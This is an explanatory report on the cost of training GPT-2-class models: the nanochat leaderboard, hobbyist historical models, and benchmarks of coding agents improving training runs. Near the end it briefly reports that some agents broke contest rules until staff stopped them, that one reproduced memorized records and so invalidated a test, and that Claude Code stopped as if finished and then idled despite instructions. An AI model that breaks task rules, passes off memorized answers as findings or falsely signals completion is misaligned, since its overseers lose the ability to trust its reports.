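When Karpathy released nanochat, he estimated that a model would need 26 layers instead of 20 to beat GPT-2, and that training it would take about 12 hours and cost about $300. He then set out to lower that cost, and in January 2026 he opened a public leaderboard for the time it takes eight H100s to train a model that beats GPT-2's CORE score. The costs below use his price of $24 an hour for the eight-H100 machine.

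| Date | Main change | Hours | Cost | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's GPT-2 | 168 | $43,000 | 0.2565 |
| October 2025 | First nanochat recipe, 26 layers | about 12 | about $300 | slightly above GPT-2 |
| January 29, 2026 | Faster attention, changes to the model's design | 3.04 | $73 | 0.2585 |
| February 2 | Less precise arithmetic | 2.91 | $70 | 0.2578 |
| February 5 | More text in each training step | 2.76 | $66 | 0.2602 |
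| March 4 | Different web pages | 2.02 | $48 | 0.2571 |
| March 9 | Changes found by AI agents | 1.80 | $43 | 0.2690 |
| March 14 | Further changes found by AI agents | 1.65 | $40 | above GPT-2 |

The entries up to March 9 come from Karpathy's *Leaderboard* notes (2026), and the last comes from RepoPilot, a site that summarizes code projects. According to nanochat's front page in March 2026, the $48 run could cost about $15 on a spot instance, a spare machine that the provider rents cheaply and can take back at any time.

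The 2019 cost of training GPT-2 is an outside estimate. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (2026), Karpathy multiplies 32 of Google's TPU v3 units by 168 hours and by the rental price at the time, $8 an hour per unit, and cites a Reddit thread and a Hugging Face page for the details. By January 2026 the training cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, dropping each year to roughly 40% of the previous year's cost.

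Karpathy says that the gains came "from everywhere" and doesn't divide them up, but the hardware's share can be estimated. In 2019 Google charged $8 an hour for a TPU v3 board with a peak speed of 420 trillion operations a second. An H100, at about $3 an hour, is more than twice as fast. A dollar therefore bought about six times as much arithmetic in 2026, if the chips ran at full speed. That leaves a factor of nearly 100 for software, algorithms and data together.

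Software determines how much of the chip's speed the training run uses. nanochat relies on FlashAttention 3, a newer version of the memory-saving attention method that Stanford's students write themselves, and on a PyTorch feature that merges many small operations into fewer large ones. The February 2 entry uses the H100's ability to do arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 16-bit ones but faster to process. Each training step improved the model slightly less, but the steps were enough faster that the run finished 4% sooner.

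The model is still a transformer, but the algorithms have changed a good deal since 2019. For the main weight matrices in each layer, nanochat replaces the Adam optimizer with a newer one, Muon. In three out of four layers, attention covers only the last 1,024 tokens, which reduces computation. Extra tables of parameters feed information about each token directly into the attention step, which adds almost no computation because the program only looks up rows. Many of these ideas came from modded-nanogpt, an earlier contest to train a small model as fast as possible.

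Two nanochat runs show how much such changes matter. The October model, trained with 3.9 × 10¹⁹ operations, fell short of GPT-2, while the January model beat it using about a tenth more, 4.3 × 10¹⁹. Both runs used the same kind of machine and the same collection of web pages, so neither hardware nor data can explain the difference.

The biggest single gain on the leaderboard came from changing the training data, and nobody seems to have predicted it. Karpathy had tried several times to replace FineWeb-Edu with other collections, and every attempt made the model worse. Then a user called ddudek tried ClimbMix, a collection from Nvidia, and the training time fell by 27%.

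The $40 is based on the leaderboard time, which covers only the pretraining steps of one successful run. The tests, the chat stages and the experiments that led to the recipe cost extra. When Karpathy repeated the March 4 run seven times, the CORE scores ranged from 0.2512 to 0.2677, and three fell below GPT-2's. A single $48 run at that point therefore had a fair chance of missing the target.

A nanochat model with the same CORE score as GPT-2 may well be better at science questions and worse at imitating a news report or a piece of fiction. Several of CORE's 22 tests cover school science or general knowledge, and FineWeb-Edu consists of pages that a program selected for their educational value. OpenAI collected GPT-2's text from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and had no such tests in mind. The price of matching GPT-2 has certainly collapsed, but the exact factor depends on how the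 models are compared.

### The model OpenAI held back

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the largest, with 1.5 billion. The company feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam and phishing. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November. Between releases, it looked for misuse and worked with outside researchers on detecting generated text.

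In August 2019, before the nine-month delay ended, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their own model the same size as the largest GPT-2. They trained it with about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing from Google. They argued that others could do the same and that researchers needed such models to study defenses.

By November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Misuse could have gone unnoticed, however, because generated text is hard to recognize and the people who post it rarely disclose it. In October 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used a public version of GPT-2 to write about a thousand comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid program, and submitted them to the federal website for public comments. They made up more than half of the comments the site received on the proposal, and people who later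 tried to distinguish them from human comments did no better than chance. Weiss then told the agency what he had done and withdrew the comments.

GPT-2 was good enough for at least one of the uses that worried OpenAI, but the widespread harm that some people expected did not visibly follow. The staged release could slow others down only while training such a model cost tens of thousands of dollars and took some expertise. Now that training one takes $40 and one command, a staged release would slow down almost nobody. But the fall in price did little to spread GPT-2's abilities, because anyone has been able to download the full model for free since November 2019. A person who trains an equivalent today gains an understanding of the process and control over the training data, but no abilities that the free model didn't already offer.

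### Handwritten code, then agents

AI wrote very little of the original nanochat, even though Karpathy had coined the term "vibe coding" earlier in 2025 for telling a model what you want and accepting whatever code it writes. In *Inventor of Vibe Coding Admits He Hand-Coded His New Project*, Tangermann quotes him as saying the code was "basically entirely hand-written". Karpathy had tried the coding agents Claude and Codex a few times and found them "net unhelpful", possibly because the project was too different from the code they were trained on.

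He explained this further in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Building nanochat took him a bit more than a month. He typed much of the code himself and let an AI autocomplete finish the lines, since going to the right place and typing a few letters was quicker than describing what he wanted in English. The agents kept treating his code as ordinary code. For example, eight GPUs that train on different pieces of text have to combine their gradients before each update. Karpathy had written his own routine for this inside the optimizer, but the agents kept trying to add PyTorch's standard component. They also added error handling that he didn't want and called outdated functions.

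Agents did help in two places. Karpathy let them write part of the code that generates the report at the end of a run, where a mistake would do little damage. They also helped him rewrite the tokenizer in Rust, a fast programming language that he did not know well. He already had a Python version that he fully understood, and he had tests to check that the two versions agreed.

Karpathy's experience is good evidence about how the agents of 2025 worked for an expert with strong views on how the code should look, but weaker evidence about what they could do for a beginner. Someone who only wanted a working chatbot wouldn't have minded PyTorch's standard component or some needless error handling. Karpathy had also built every part of such a pipeline before, so he needed little of the knowledge an assistant could have supplied.

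In December 2025 Karpathy noticed that he was writing 20% of his code and handing 80% to an agent, the reverse of his earlier split. *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026) reports that by March 2026 he told an interviewer he had hardly typed a line since. He was talking about his programming in general, but by then agents had become useful on nanochat too. He credits every improvement in the March 9 leaderboard entry to agents that ran experiments on their own, using a 12-layer model that takes about five minutes to train.

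The agents had an easier starting point in March than in October. They were changing a finished program, and each experiment ended with a measurement that showed whether the change had helped. Karpathy had chosen what to measure and written most of the program. Before accepting the result, he checked it at full size with five identical runs, because settings that suit a small model don't always suit a larger one. For instance, the amount of text per training step was right for a 12-layer model but too small for a 26-layer one. People who send in changes to nanochat may use AI too, but Karpathy asks them to declare any substantial part that a language model wrote and that they do not fully understand.

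## Amateurs who trained their own models with coding assistants

Someone who trains a model of GPT-2's quality today gets little that a free download wouldn't provide. But a historical language model, which learns only from old texts, can't be made by adapting an ordinary model. Ordinary models learn about modern things such as computers and atomic bombs from their training data, and fine-tuning on Victorian novels does not remove that knowledge. Hayk Grigorian gives this as his reason for not starting from GPT-2 in *TimeCapsule LLM*, the description of his own historical model. Ready-made web collections are unsuitable too, so anyone who wants such a model has to find old text, clean it and pretrain from random parameters. This makes these projects a useful test of what one person can do.

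### TimeCapsuleLLM: nineteenth-century London

Grigorian is a computer science student in the class of 2026 at a college in Pennsylvania, according to Muhlenberg College's *Yahoo!Tech* (2026). He limited his model to texts published in London between 1800 and 1875. He trained the first two versions on a gaming PC and rented an A100, the data-center chip that preceded the H100, for the third. The sizes below come from his description, his list of releases, *TimeCapsuleLLM 1800-1875 London*, and Popular Science's *This AI thinks it’s the 1800s*. The last column is an estimate that assumes 4.8 characters per token, as in nanochat, and one pass over the text.

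| Version | Parameters | Text | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | 16 million | 187 MB | 2.4 |
| v0.5 | 123 million | 435 MB | 0.7 |
| v1 | 700 million | 6.25 GB | 1.9 |
| v2 | 1.2 billion | 90 GB | 16 |

The first three versions were trained on at most an eighth of the text that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter calls for, and their output was poor. Asked "Who art Henry?", v0 answered, "I know that man, I have did not a black, the storm." The next version wrote mostly grammatical sentences in a Victorian style, but it invented facts and sometimes produced "Digitized by Google", which appeared in the scanned training text.

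Grigorian was most pleased with a passage from v1. He gave the model the opening "It was the year of our Lord 1834", and it continued with London streets "filled with protest and petition" and a mention of Lord Palmerston. He found that there had been a real protest that year and concluded that the model was beginning to remember its training text. Popular Science notes that Palmerston was foreign secretary at the time. But this is only one sample, and such a prominent politician must appear often in London texts of the period, so the model could have produced his name near a protest without having learned any link between them. A few lines later, the passage loses coherence and describes men who "first settled in the Gospel at Jerusalem". Even the sample text from the 90 GB release is not consistently coherent.

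Grigorian does not credit a coding assistant in his description of the project. He trained the first two versions with scripts from Karpathy's nanoGPT, an older and simpler relative of nanochat, and v1 uses the design of Microsoft's Phi-1.5. His own work was mostly on the text and the tokenizer. The project is a baseline for the others because it shows what a computer science student could do in 2025 with free code alone.

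### Mr. Chatterbox: too few books

Trip Venturella released Mr. Chatterbox, a chatbot in the character of a Victorian gentleman, in March 2026. His Hugging Face profile lists Barkley OKRP, an advertising agency, as his organization. This suggests that he doesn't build models for a living, though he may know how to program.

He started from the British Library's scanned nineteenth-century books, kept those from Queen Victoria's reign, and dropped any with a text-recognition confidence below 0.65. That left 28,035 books, or 2.93 billion tokens. He used nanochat to train a model with about 340 million parameters on them, so most of the training code was again Karpathy's.

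The hard part was teaching the model to converse. Venturella first tried plays by Oscar Wilde and George Bernard Shaw, but they contained too few exchanges. He then extracted dialogue from the books, with poor results. Finally, he had two modern models, Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, write conversations for the fine-tuning. AI's documented contribution to this project was therefore training data rather than code. Willison (2026), in *Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model you can run*, noted with regret that using these conversations weakened the claim that the model had learned from nothing written after 1899.

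The demo page, *Mr. Chatterbox (Beta)*, invites visitors to ask about the railways or Mr. Darwin's theories and warns that some answers may be "a little wonky". Willison asked how to behave at dinner, and the model replied that such trivialities could surely not engage his attention. He enjoyed the Victorian flavor but called the model "pretty terrible" and rarely got a useful answer. It reminded him of a Markov chain, a much older kind of program that picks each word using statistics about the previous few words.

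Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model of this size needs 6.8 billion training tokens, and Venturella had 43% of that. Willison did the same calculation and guessed that a useful conversational partner would need at least four times as much text as Venturella had.

The shortage of training text explains only part of the model's weakness. In the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, the penalty for too little text shrinks slowly as text is added (the fitted exponent β is 0.28). Going from 2.93 to 6.8 billion tokens would reduce that penalty by only about a fifth, and would not change the penalty for having few parameters. Karpathy's $100 nanochat model was trained on nearly four times as much text as Venturella's, with the full 20 tokens per parameter, and it still generated the statement that it was a veterinary doctor when Willison tried it.

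A smaller model would not have helped either. Mr. Chatterbox would have met the ratio exactly with 147 million parameters, but the ratio is a guide to dividing a fixed compute budget, and Venturella was short of text rather than compute. One pass over his books takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, or roughly $16 of H100 time at the November price.

A course project later repeated the work with a model of 352 million parameters and conversations from Claude Haiku, and published its measurements in *Mr. Chatterbox (340M)*. An AI model scored the answers to 25 prompts:

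| Training | Answers that responded to the prompt | Answers in period style |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 12% | 84% |
| Fine-tuning on single exchanges | 56% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning on a cleaned mix of conversations (released version) | 76% | 92% |
| A further stage of fine-tuning | 84% | 16% |
| The same stage with a corrected learning rate | 64% | 96% |

With so few prompts, two answers are worth eight percentage points, so the smaller differences mean little. The two large differences show that almost all of the model's ability to respond came from conversations that a modern model had written, and that fine-tuning it too heavily made it sound like a modern assistant.

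The plan was to train only on Victorian books, but the code never included this restriction, so the training text covers the whole century. One of the model's answers described the omnibus as "not yet common", which would put the speaker around 1830. Other answers described the speaker as having no body, as a correspondent by post, and as a man of business with a wife.

### Cristi Constantin's three months of cleaning text

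Grigorian's posts on Reddit inspired Cristi Constantin, who wanted a Victorian chatbot of his own. He used AI daily at work, had run training and fine-tuning pipelines there, and had built tiny neural networks in C and Python, but he did not know how people usually build a language model. Constantin (2026) recounts in *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* that he spent a week searching and questioning several chatbots, then worked on the project every day from late February to late May, even when he was sick.

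Constantin describes the code as "semi-vibe-coded" with whatever language models he had available in his editor, and says he checked every function and understands what every file does. His final model has 340 million parameters, the Llama design and a cutoff at 1900. He prepared the text and trained the smaller versions on his own PC, then rented GPUs for the final one. The project cost about $80 in GPU time.

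At the November price, $80 buys 27 hours on an H100. At Hugging Face's measured speed, a model of this size could train on almost 15 billion tokens in that time, twice the rule's recommended amount. Constantin rented from three companies and spent some of the money on trials, so the real figure was probably lower, but computing time clearly does not account for the three months he spent on the project.

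Preparing the data was difficult. Old text exists in several public collections, including Project Gutenberg, the Internet Archive and scanned newspapers, but they overlap and many of the scans are bad. Constantin threw out every document he couldn't date, however good it was. He tried to establish the year of every book in Project Gutenberg but could be certain of only 5,300. To find duplicates, he first had a server compare texts by meaning, but it got through only a tenth of his short texts in a week running day and night. He then compared the texts directly, ignoring capitalization and spaces. He also tried five databases for storing the collection. One took up too much disk space, and another had no way to list what he had put into it.

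Constantin made his most instructive mistake with an early model of 14 million parameters. The program read the files in alphabetical order, which happened to put the clean books first. When it reached a collection called Time-Capsule, apparently Grigorian's, full of broken words from bad scans, the loss on held-out text jumped and the model got steadily worse. Constantin was stuck until he began to filter out the bad documents.

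Any coding assistant can shuffle a list of files in one line, but someone has to know that the order matters and look at the scans before training on them. Both mistakes were errors of judgement, and neither produced an error message. Constantin's review of every function might not have caught them, because each function could work as intended while the model learned from bad data.

Constantin made a smaller misjudgement about several hundred documents that his quality filter had scored highly. They looked like nonsense to him, and he guessed that they weren't English. When he shared the article on Hacker News, a programmers' forum where he posts as croqaz, readers recognized the sample as Welsh, and one translated a sentence from it. He was right to keep this text out of an English model, but the filter's score alone would have let it in.

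Constantin spent most of his three months on text that no assistant could simply produce for him, so using AI for the code did not take away the journey, as another reader complained it had.

He also told the forum that most models this small had depressed him, but that finding a few good ones, including SmolLM2-135M, had made him think one was worth trying. That comparison was too encouraging, because Hugging Face trained SmolLM2-135M on 2 trillion tokens, over a hundred times what Constantin could have afforded.

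In May he had published the base model and was still working on the chat version. He calls it a toy, warns that it invents things, and cannot guarantee that no text from after 1900 got into the training data. By then there were far larger historical models. Talkie, for example, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens written before 1930, according to *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)* (Sloan, 2026). That is 20 tokens per parameter, so enough old text exists for a much better model if a team can gather it. Training on that much text would cost about $54,000 at the rental price and speed used above.

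### An agent that ran the experiments

In Constantin's project, a person decided what to try next. Mello, an artist who had recently left Anthropic, gave more of that work to the assistant. Mello explains in *My first language model* that the idea was to let a large model, Claude Opus 4.8, train one small enough for a laptop. Mello set up an environment around nanoGPT in which Claude could change the code, train the model, measure the result and write it up. Mello already had experience, having built a coding agent almost entirely with Claude Code.

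The first model had 10.7 million parameters and trained for 16 minutes on 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare. *Model Card — shakespeare-nanogpt-1 (v1)*, from sup computer, the studio Mello set up for such models, describes the output as "locally plausible, globally nonsense". Claude then ran four rounds of changes under human oversight. The score is in bits per character, the total loss on a fixed test text converted to bits and divided by the number of characters. Lower is better, and scores can be compared between models with different tokenizers. The numbers come from sup computer's *Model Card — shakespeare-nanogpt-2 (v2)*.

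| Round | Change | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 MB of Shakespeare | 2.395 |
| 1 | The complete works, five times as much text | 2.036 |
| 2 | A more modern transformer design | 2.004 |
| 3 | GPT-2's tokenizer | 1.919 |
| 4 | Longer training and stronger dropout | 1.947 |

Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training to discourage memorization. In round 4 it didn't help, and the samples got stuck repeating "Romeo, Romeo". That round also used the most Claude tokens of the four. Three quarters of the total improvement had come from round 1, when Claude dealt with the shortage of text. Each score comes from a single run, so the small changes in rounds 2 and 4 could be chance, as sup computer acknowledges.

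A later version, trained with Claude Fable 5 as the researcher, added plays by Marlowe, Jonson and other contemporaries of Shakespeare to the training data and replaced GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,000 tokens with one of 1,024. The vocabulary table had taken up about two thirds of the parameters in the previous model, as it had in the one Copes trained on children's stories. The new model reached 1.831 with 11 million parameters, compared with 1.919 for the previous one with 30 million (sup computer's *Model Card — shakespeare-nanogpt-3 (v3)*).

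A numerical fault had made the previous round's comparison between vocabularies unfair. On the Mac, 16-bit arithmetic overflowed in models with large vocabularies, so they trained properly only at a very low learning rate. Repeating the runs in 32-bit arithmetic fixed this and left the small vocabulary only 0.012 ahead of GPT-2's, which is within the noise. The small vocabulary's advantage is that it needs only a third as many parameters.

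Claude supplied some judgement here, most clearly when it identified the lack of text as the main problem. This was easier because a run took about 20 minutes, the test text stayed the same throughout, and a bad idea, like the one in round 4, showed up in the score right away. Constantin had no such score to help him choose which books to keep. The small model also still only mimics its training text. In one sample, Juliet says, "This day'st thou not married thee this land".

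### NanoColibri: taking turns on one GPU

In August 2026, a few volunteers led by a developer who uses the name vovaRL trained a chat model called NanoColibri for $180 to $260. *Training a 2.7B MoE from scratch for $200*, their account of the project, does not credit a coding assistant, but it shows what cooperation can and cannot add to a small budget.

Each step of pretraining starts from the parameters that the previous step produced, so volunteers cannot each train a piece and join the pieces afterward, as they would with ordinary software. Data centers do spread each step over many GPUs, but those GPUs need very fast connections. The volunteers took turns instead. Each one claimed the run, downloaded the parameters and the optimizer's state, trained for a while on one GPU, uploaded the result and released the claim.

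If two people trained the same stretch, the second upload would destroy a day of the other's work. The system therefore checked whether the run was free and, if so, claimed it in a single operation, so two people could not claim it at once. A claim expired unless the program kept renewing it, so a rented machine that disappeared would not hold the run indefinitely. The group completed 20,000 steps on 5.2 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, followed by a short fine-tuning on conversations, in about 90 H100-hours.

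NanoColibri is a mixture-of-experts model with 2.7 billion parameters, and it uses 341 million of them for each token. In most layers, a router scores 64 small networks, called experts, picks the best ones and combines their outputs. The volunteers want later models of this kind to run on laptops with too little memory to hold them, by reading experts from the disk as needed. They therefore planned to use just one expert per token when the model runs.

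Training with only one chosen expert would have failed. The router divides each chosen expert's score by the total for all the chosen experts, so a single expert's weight is always s/s = 1. Changing that score doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero and the router stays as random as it was at the start. The volunteers therefore trained with two experts, which makes the weights depend on the relative scores and lets the router learn.

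They compared the result with two ordinary models trained on a similar number of tokens. The scores, from the model card *NanoColibri Instruct*, are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Guessing | NanoColibri, 5.4 billion tokens | Pythia-410M, 6.3 billion | Cerebras-GPT-256M, 5.1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 0 | 26.3 | 26.3 | 29.3 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 50 | 62.7 | 59.8 | 61.3 |
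| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 50 | 49.2 | 50.9 | 51.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 25 | 43.4 | 41.3 | 41.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 22.8 | 18.8 | 17.0 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 25 | 22.0 | 15.6 | 15.8 |
| HellaSwag (how a scene continues) | 25 | 31.1 | 27.0 | 27.4 |

NanoColibri beats both the Pythia model and Cerebras-GPT on five of the seven tests, but all three models do worse than guessing on two of those five, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA. Cerebras-GPT is the fairer comparison because the Pythia model was only about 2% of the way through its learning-rate schedule, which puts it at a disadvantage.

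The volunteers attribute NanoColibri's lead to the extra parameters in its mixture of experts, but the training text could explain it just as well. Pythia and Cerebras-GPT were trained on the Pile, an older and broader collection, while NanoColibri was trained on educational pages from FineWeb-Edu, which suit the science tests. The volunteers themselves partly blame the lack of fiction in FineWeb-Edu for the model's weak result on LAMBADA, which uses passages from novels. They would need to train a model without a mixture of experts on the same pages to separate the two explanations.

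Comparing models trained on the same number of tokens also leaves out cost. This run took 90 hours on an H100. By the usual formula, counting only the parameters each token uses, the training required about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ operations, which would take 10 hours at the speed Hugging Face measured. The 90 hours include some overhead, and mixtures of experts are hard to run efficiently. Still, Karpathy's $100 nanochat run did more than three times as much arithmetic in about 31 GPU-hours. Someone who only wanted the best chatbot for the money would have done better with nanochat.

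NanoColibri falls well short of the best small models. On a differently scored version of HellaSwag, it gets 35.6%, compared with 54.5% for SmolLM2-360M, which uses about as many parameters per token. vovaRL attributes the gap to data, not architecture, since SmolLM2-360M was trained on 4 trillion tokens, 740 times as many as NanoColibri. Pythia-410M's results support this view. With the same design, its average over the seven tests rose from 34.2% after 6.3 billion tokens to 41.9% after 300 billion.

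NanoColibri's training data, though, was limited mostly by money. FineWeb-Edu is free and far larger than the part the volunteers used, but training a 360-million-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens would cost about $23,000 at the November price, roughly a hundred times their budget. Venturella, by contrast, could easily afford the computing time but had too few books.

The group admits to two mistakes. They tried to measure how fast the model would run from disk on a small machine by limiting its memory on a rented server. But the server had so much spare memory that the operating system kept the whole model file in RAM, and the test never read from the disk. They noticed because the speed hardly changed however low they set the limit. They had also chosen a schedule that reduced the learning rate almost to zero by the planned end of training, which left no good way to train the model further.

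A student's 320-million-parameter model suggests that the second mistake is easier to reverse than it sounds. After the learning rate had fully decayed, the student raised it again and trained for another half hour. In *PebbleGPT 320M Instruct*, strectelite reports that the ARC-Easy score rose from 37.7% to 56.4%, the most improvement for the effort of any step in the project.

### Failures and missing builders

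People mostly publish models that work, so these projects are a biased sample. Their reported costs are also biased, because a figure for the final run leaves out earlier runs and hardly anyone counts their own time. *Small Dog, Small Language Model*, which describes training a 91-million-parameter model to write stories about a pet dog, reports spending $1.50 on the final run and about $5 on all three runs.

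Some builders publish their failures, including the software company Tag1, which wrote its own training program in the programming language Rust. After 5.7 days of training on Shakespeare, its largest early model completed "To be, or not to" with "bees!" Later, a model with 3.7 million parameters did far worse than one with 1.2 million. The team spent two days looking for the cause and rewrote the code that computes gradients. The cause was a forgotten limit in the code that loads the text, which had let through only 9% of Shakespeare, and the larger model had memorized that portion.

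Tag1 also seems to have missed an error. It warns readers not to compare perplexity, a measure derived from the loss, between models with different tokenizers. It then reports that a model trained on children's stories had a perplexity of 24.66 on Shakespeare before training on any of his work, compared with 92 for the best model trained only on Shakespeare. The team had made a new tokenizer for the first model, so much of the difference may come from the change of tokenizer. The team are professional programmers, but the mistake was in interpreting the scores, and running the code would not have revealed it.

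Sun (2026) went further in *nanochat d24 base champion* and published eight fine-tuning mixtures that had failed to beat an existing recipe on a single gaming GPU. But Sun and Tag1 both ended up with a working model. People who gave up after a week rarely write about it, and nobody knows how many there are.

Detailed accounts by builders with no programming background are hard to find. In *The Independent AI Researcher in 2026* (2026), Claude Code wrote most of a small experimental language model, but its human partner directed the design and reviewed the output. Mello and Constantin could also read the code they were given. Venturella comes closest to an exception, but only because so little about his training is on record. Apps such as Language Model Builder let people without programming skills train a model, but only by following steps that a programmer has set up. None of these projects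 shows whether someone without programming skills, working with an agent, could have found Constantin's file order or Tag1's 9% limit.

The table gives the latest version of each of the five main projects. Amounts marked "est." come from the formula and prices used above, and cost estimates assume one pass over the text.

| Project | Builder's skill | AI's part | Computing cost | Training text | Result |
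|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM v2 | Computer science student | None credited | $360 (est.) | 19 billion tokens (est.) | Period style, often incoherent |
| Mr. Chatterbox | Used nanochat; background unclear | Wrote practice conversations | $16 (est.) | 2.93 billion tokens | Charming, rarely useful |
| Constantin's model | Programmer, new to building language models | Wrote much of the code | $80 | Up to 15 billion tokens (est.) | Base model that its builder calls a toy |
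| shakespeare-nanogpt-3 | Former Anthropic employee who had built a coding agent | Ran the experiments | Own laptop, plus use of Claude | 7.85 million characters | Imitates Shakespeare without meaning |
| NanoColibri | Small group with advanced technical knowledge | None credited | $180–260 | 5.4 billion tokens | Slightly better than older models given similar amounts of text |

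## Tests of coding agents on the training of small models

The amateur projects don't show clearly how much of the skill came from the assistant, because Constantin and Mello could both read code and neither repeated the work without AI. Several research groups have tried to measure the agent's part directly by giving it a small training program and a score to improve, with little or no human help. Getting a known recipe to run, tuning it and inventing a better one are different abilities, and these tests mostly measure the last two.

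### A race to the same loss

Most of the tests use the NanoGPT speedrun, also called modded-nanogpt, the contest that supplied many of nanochat's ideas. Since May 2024, contestants have competed to train a model of 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, in the shortest time on eight H100s. Training ends when the model's loss on held-out web pages falls to 3.28, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 3.8% for the correct next token. Contestants may change the model's design, the optimizer and the code, but not the hardware, the text or the target. Each record is a public script, and the next contestant starts from it.

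By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 86 seconds. In April METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Techniques taken straight from papers and software libraries had made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing work another 3.0 times, and ideas invented in the contest another 1.6 times. A researcher sorted them with help from Claude Code, so the division is rough. One of the inventions was Muon, the optimizer that nanochat uses and that the makers of much larger models such as Kimi K2 have adopted.

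The contest is useful for testing coding agents because it has one clear score and a long public history of human results. Trials are also cheap, since 86 seconds on eight H100s cost about 56 cents at the November price. But a model's training data may include descriptions of past records, the public history leaves out failed attempts, and a trick that helps a tiny model may not help a large one.

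Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent together with a human partner. METR judged none of the four to be deep, although they looked much like other recent entries. One of these agents, Station, noticed that a setting for how far back attention reaches had no effect, because the compiled code ignored it without giving an error message. People had missed this for months.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

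Karpathy's autoresearch program applies the same idea to nanochat. The agent may rewrite the file that contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop, but not the file that prepares the text and measures the result. Karpathy gives it instructions in plain English in a third file.

The agent reads the instructions and changes something in the training file. It trains the new version for exactly five minutes, then checks the loss on held-out text, measured in bits per byte. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise, it restores the previous version. It then tries another change. The time limit makes the comparison fair, because a larger model that learns more from each step also completes fewer steps in five minutes.

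In March 2026 Karpathy left an agent running for two days. Fortune (2026) reports that it carried out about 700 experiments and found about 20 changes that helped. Together they produced the March 9 record on his leaderboard, cutting the time from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%. The *Leaderboard* notes show that the new run used 8.7 tokens per parameter (leaving out the vocabulary table) instead of 9.5, which is 8% less text. Most of the gain therefore came from needing less text to reach the target, and faster code would explain only a small part.

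Some of the changes fixed oversights. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) mentions a missing scaling factor in attention and a set of parameters that had no regularization, which is normally used to keep parameters from growing too large. Karpathy has trained language models for years and had already spent months on this code, so an agent that finds what he overlooked is contributing some expertise, or at least persistence.

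Some of the 20 changes may not be real improvements. A five-minute run is a noisy measure, and among 700 attempts a few will look good by luck. Karpathy's five full-size runs confirmed that the changes worked as a group, but not that each one contributed.

In a second round, he told the agent to look for ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun. It did more tuning and also wrote new code for parts of the model, and the time fell to 1.65 hours. The agent could pick out a useful part of someone else's program and make it work in another one, though the ideas were other people's.

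### Repeating human records

A year earlier, agents had been bad at that. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turned the speedrun's history into 19 tasks. In each task, the agent gets the script of one record and has to reproduce the speedup of the next. It may also get a hint, which ranges from pseudocode to a description in the style of a research paper. Zhao and colleagues tested models such as o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the best agents recovered less than half of the speedup that people had achieved.

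This result is now outdated. When METR started Claude Opus 4.7 from a 2024 record, the agent wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements" and began adding techniques from later records by name. METR threw out these runs because the model was remembering answers instead of finding them, which made the test invalid as a measure of research ability. An assistant that has memorized the best public recipes is still useful to a builder who wants a good model.

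*NanoGPT-Bench*, which the company Intology published in May 2026, tested agents on more than reproduction. Agents had about 2.7 days on one machine with eight H100s and no internet, and Intology compared their progress with the progress people had made in five months. Codex, Claude Code and autoresearch recovered 9.3% of that human progress. They spent most of their computing time on hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as learning rate. Claude Code and autoresearch considered changes to the algorithm more often than Codex did, but tended to avoid implementing them.

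Agents did better that same month under easier conditions. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 worked for two weeks on another track of the contest. Contestants on this track may change only the optimizer and related settings, and they are scored on the number of training steps needed to reach the target loss, however long each step takes. The agents could read other contestants' public entries. Opus's entry reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the 2,990 of the best human entry.

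It took about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours on H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. Even at the H100's price, that is about $41,000 of computing time. Prime Intellect's staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check what an agent was doing, but sometimes to stop one from breaking the rules or getting stuck on one method. Claude Code repeatedly stopped as if it had finished. In its first session it was idle for about 22 hours, despite explicit instructions to continue.

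The agents also made mistakes that a careful researcher would avoid. They sometimes rejected a new optimizer without first adjusting the learning rate for it, so they may have dropped good ideas. They kept adding parts to the recipe and rarely checked whether the older parts still helped. In one round the company required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline.

### The price of a 1% improvement

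We can learn little about an agent's ability from a record unless we know how much the record cost to achieve. In July 2026 METR proposed a measure that accounts for cost, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to do better than people on small budgets, because they find the easy gains quickly, and worse on large ones, because they run out of ideas.

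METR first had to put a price on human progress. Two of the contest's most prolific contributors recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together saved 9.8% of the training time, or about 14 hours for each 1%. An AI model also estimated the work behind every record from its code. Its estimates were too low for the six records that METR could check, and after a correction they came to about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounds up to $2,500. If g(x) is the percentage improvement an agent finds for x dollars, the horizon is the x at which

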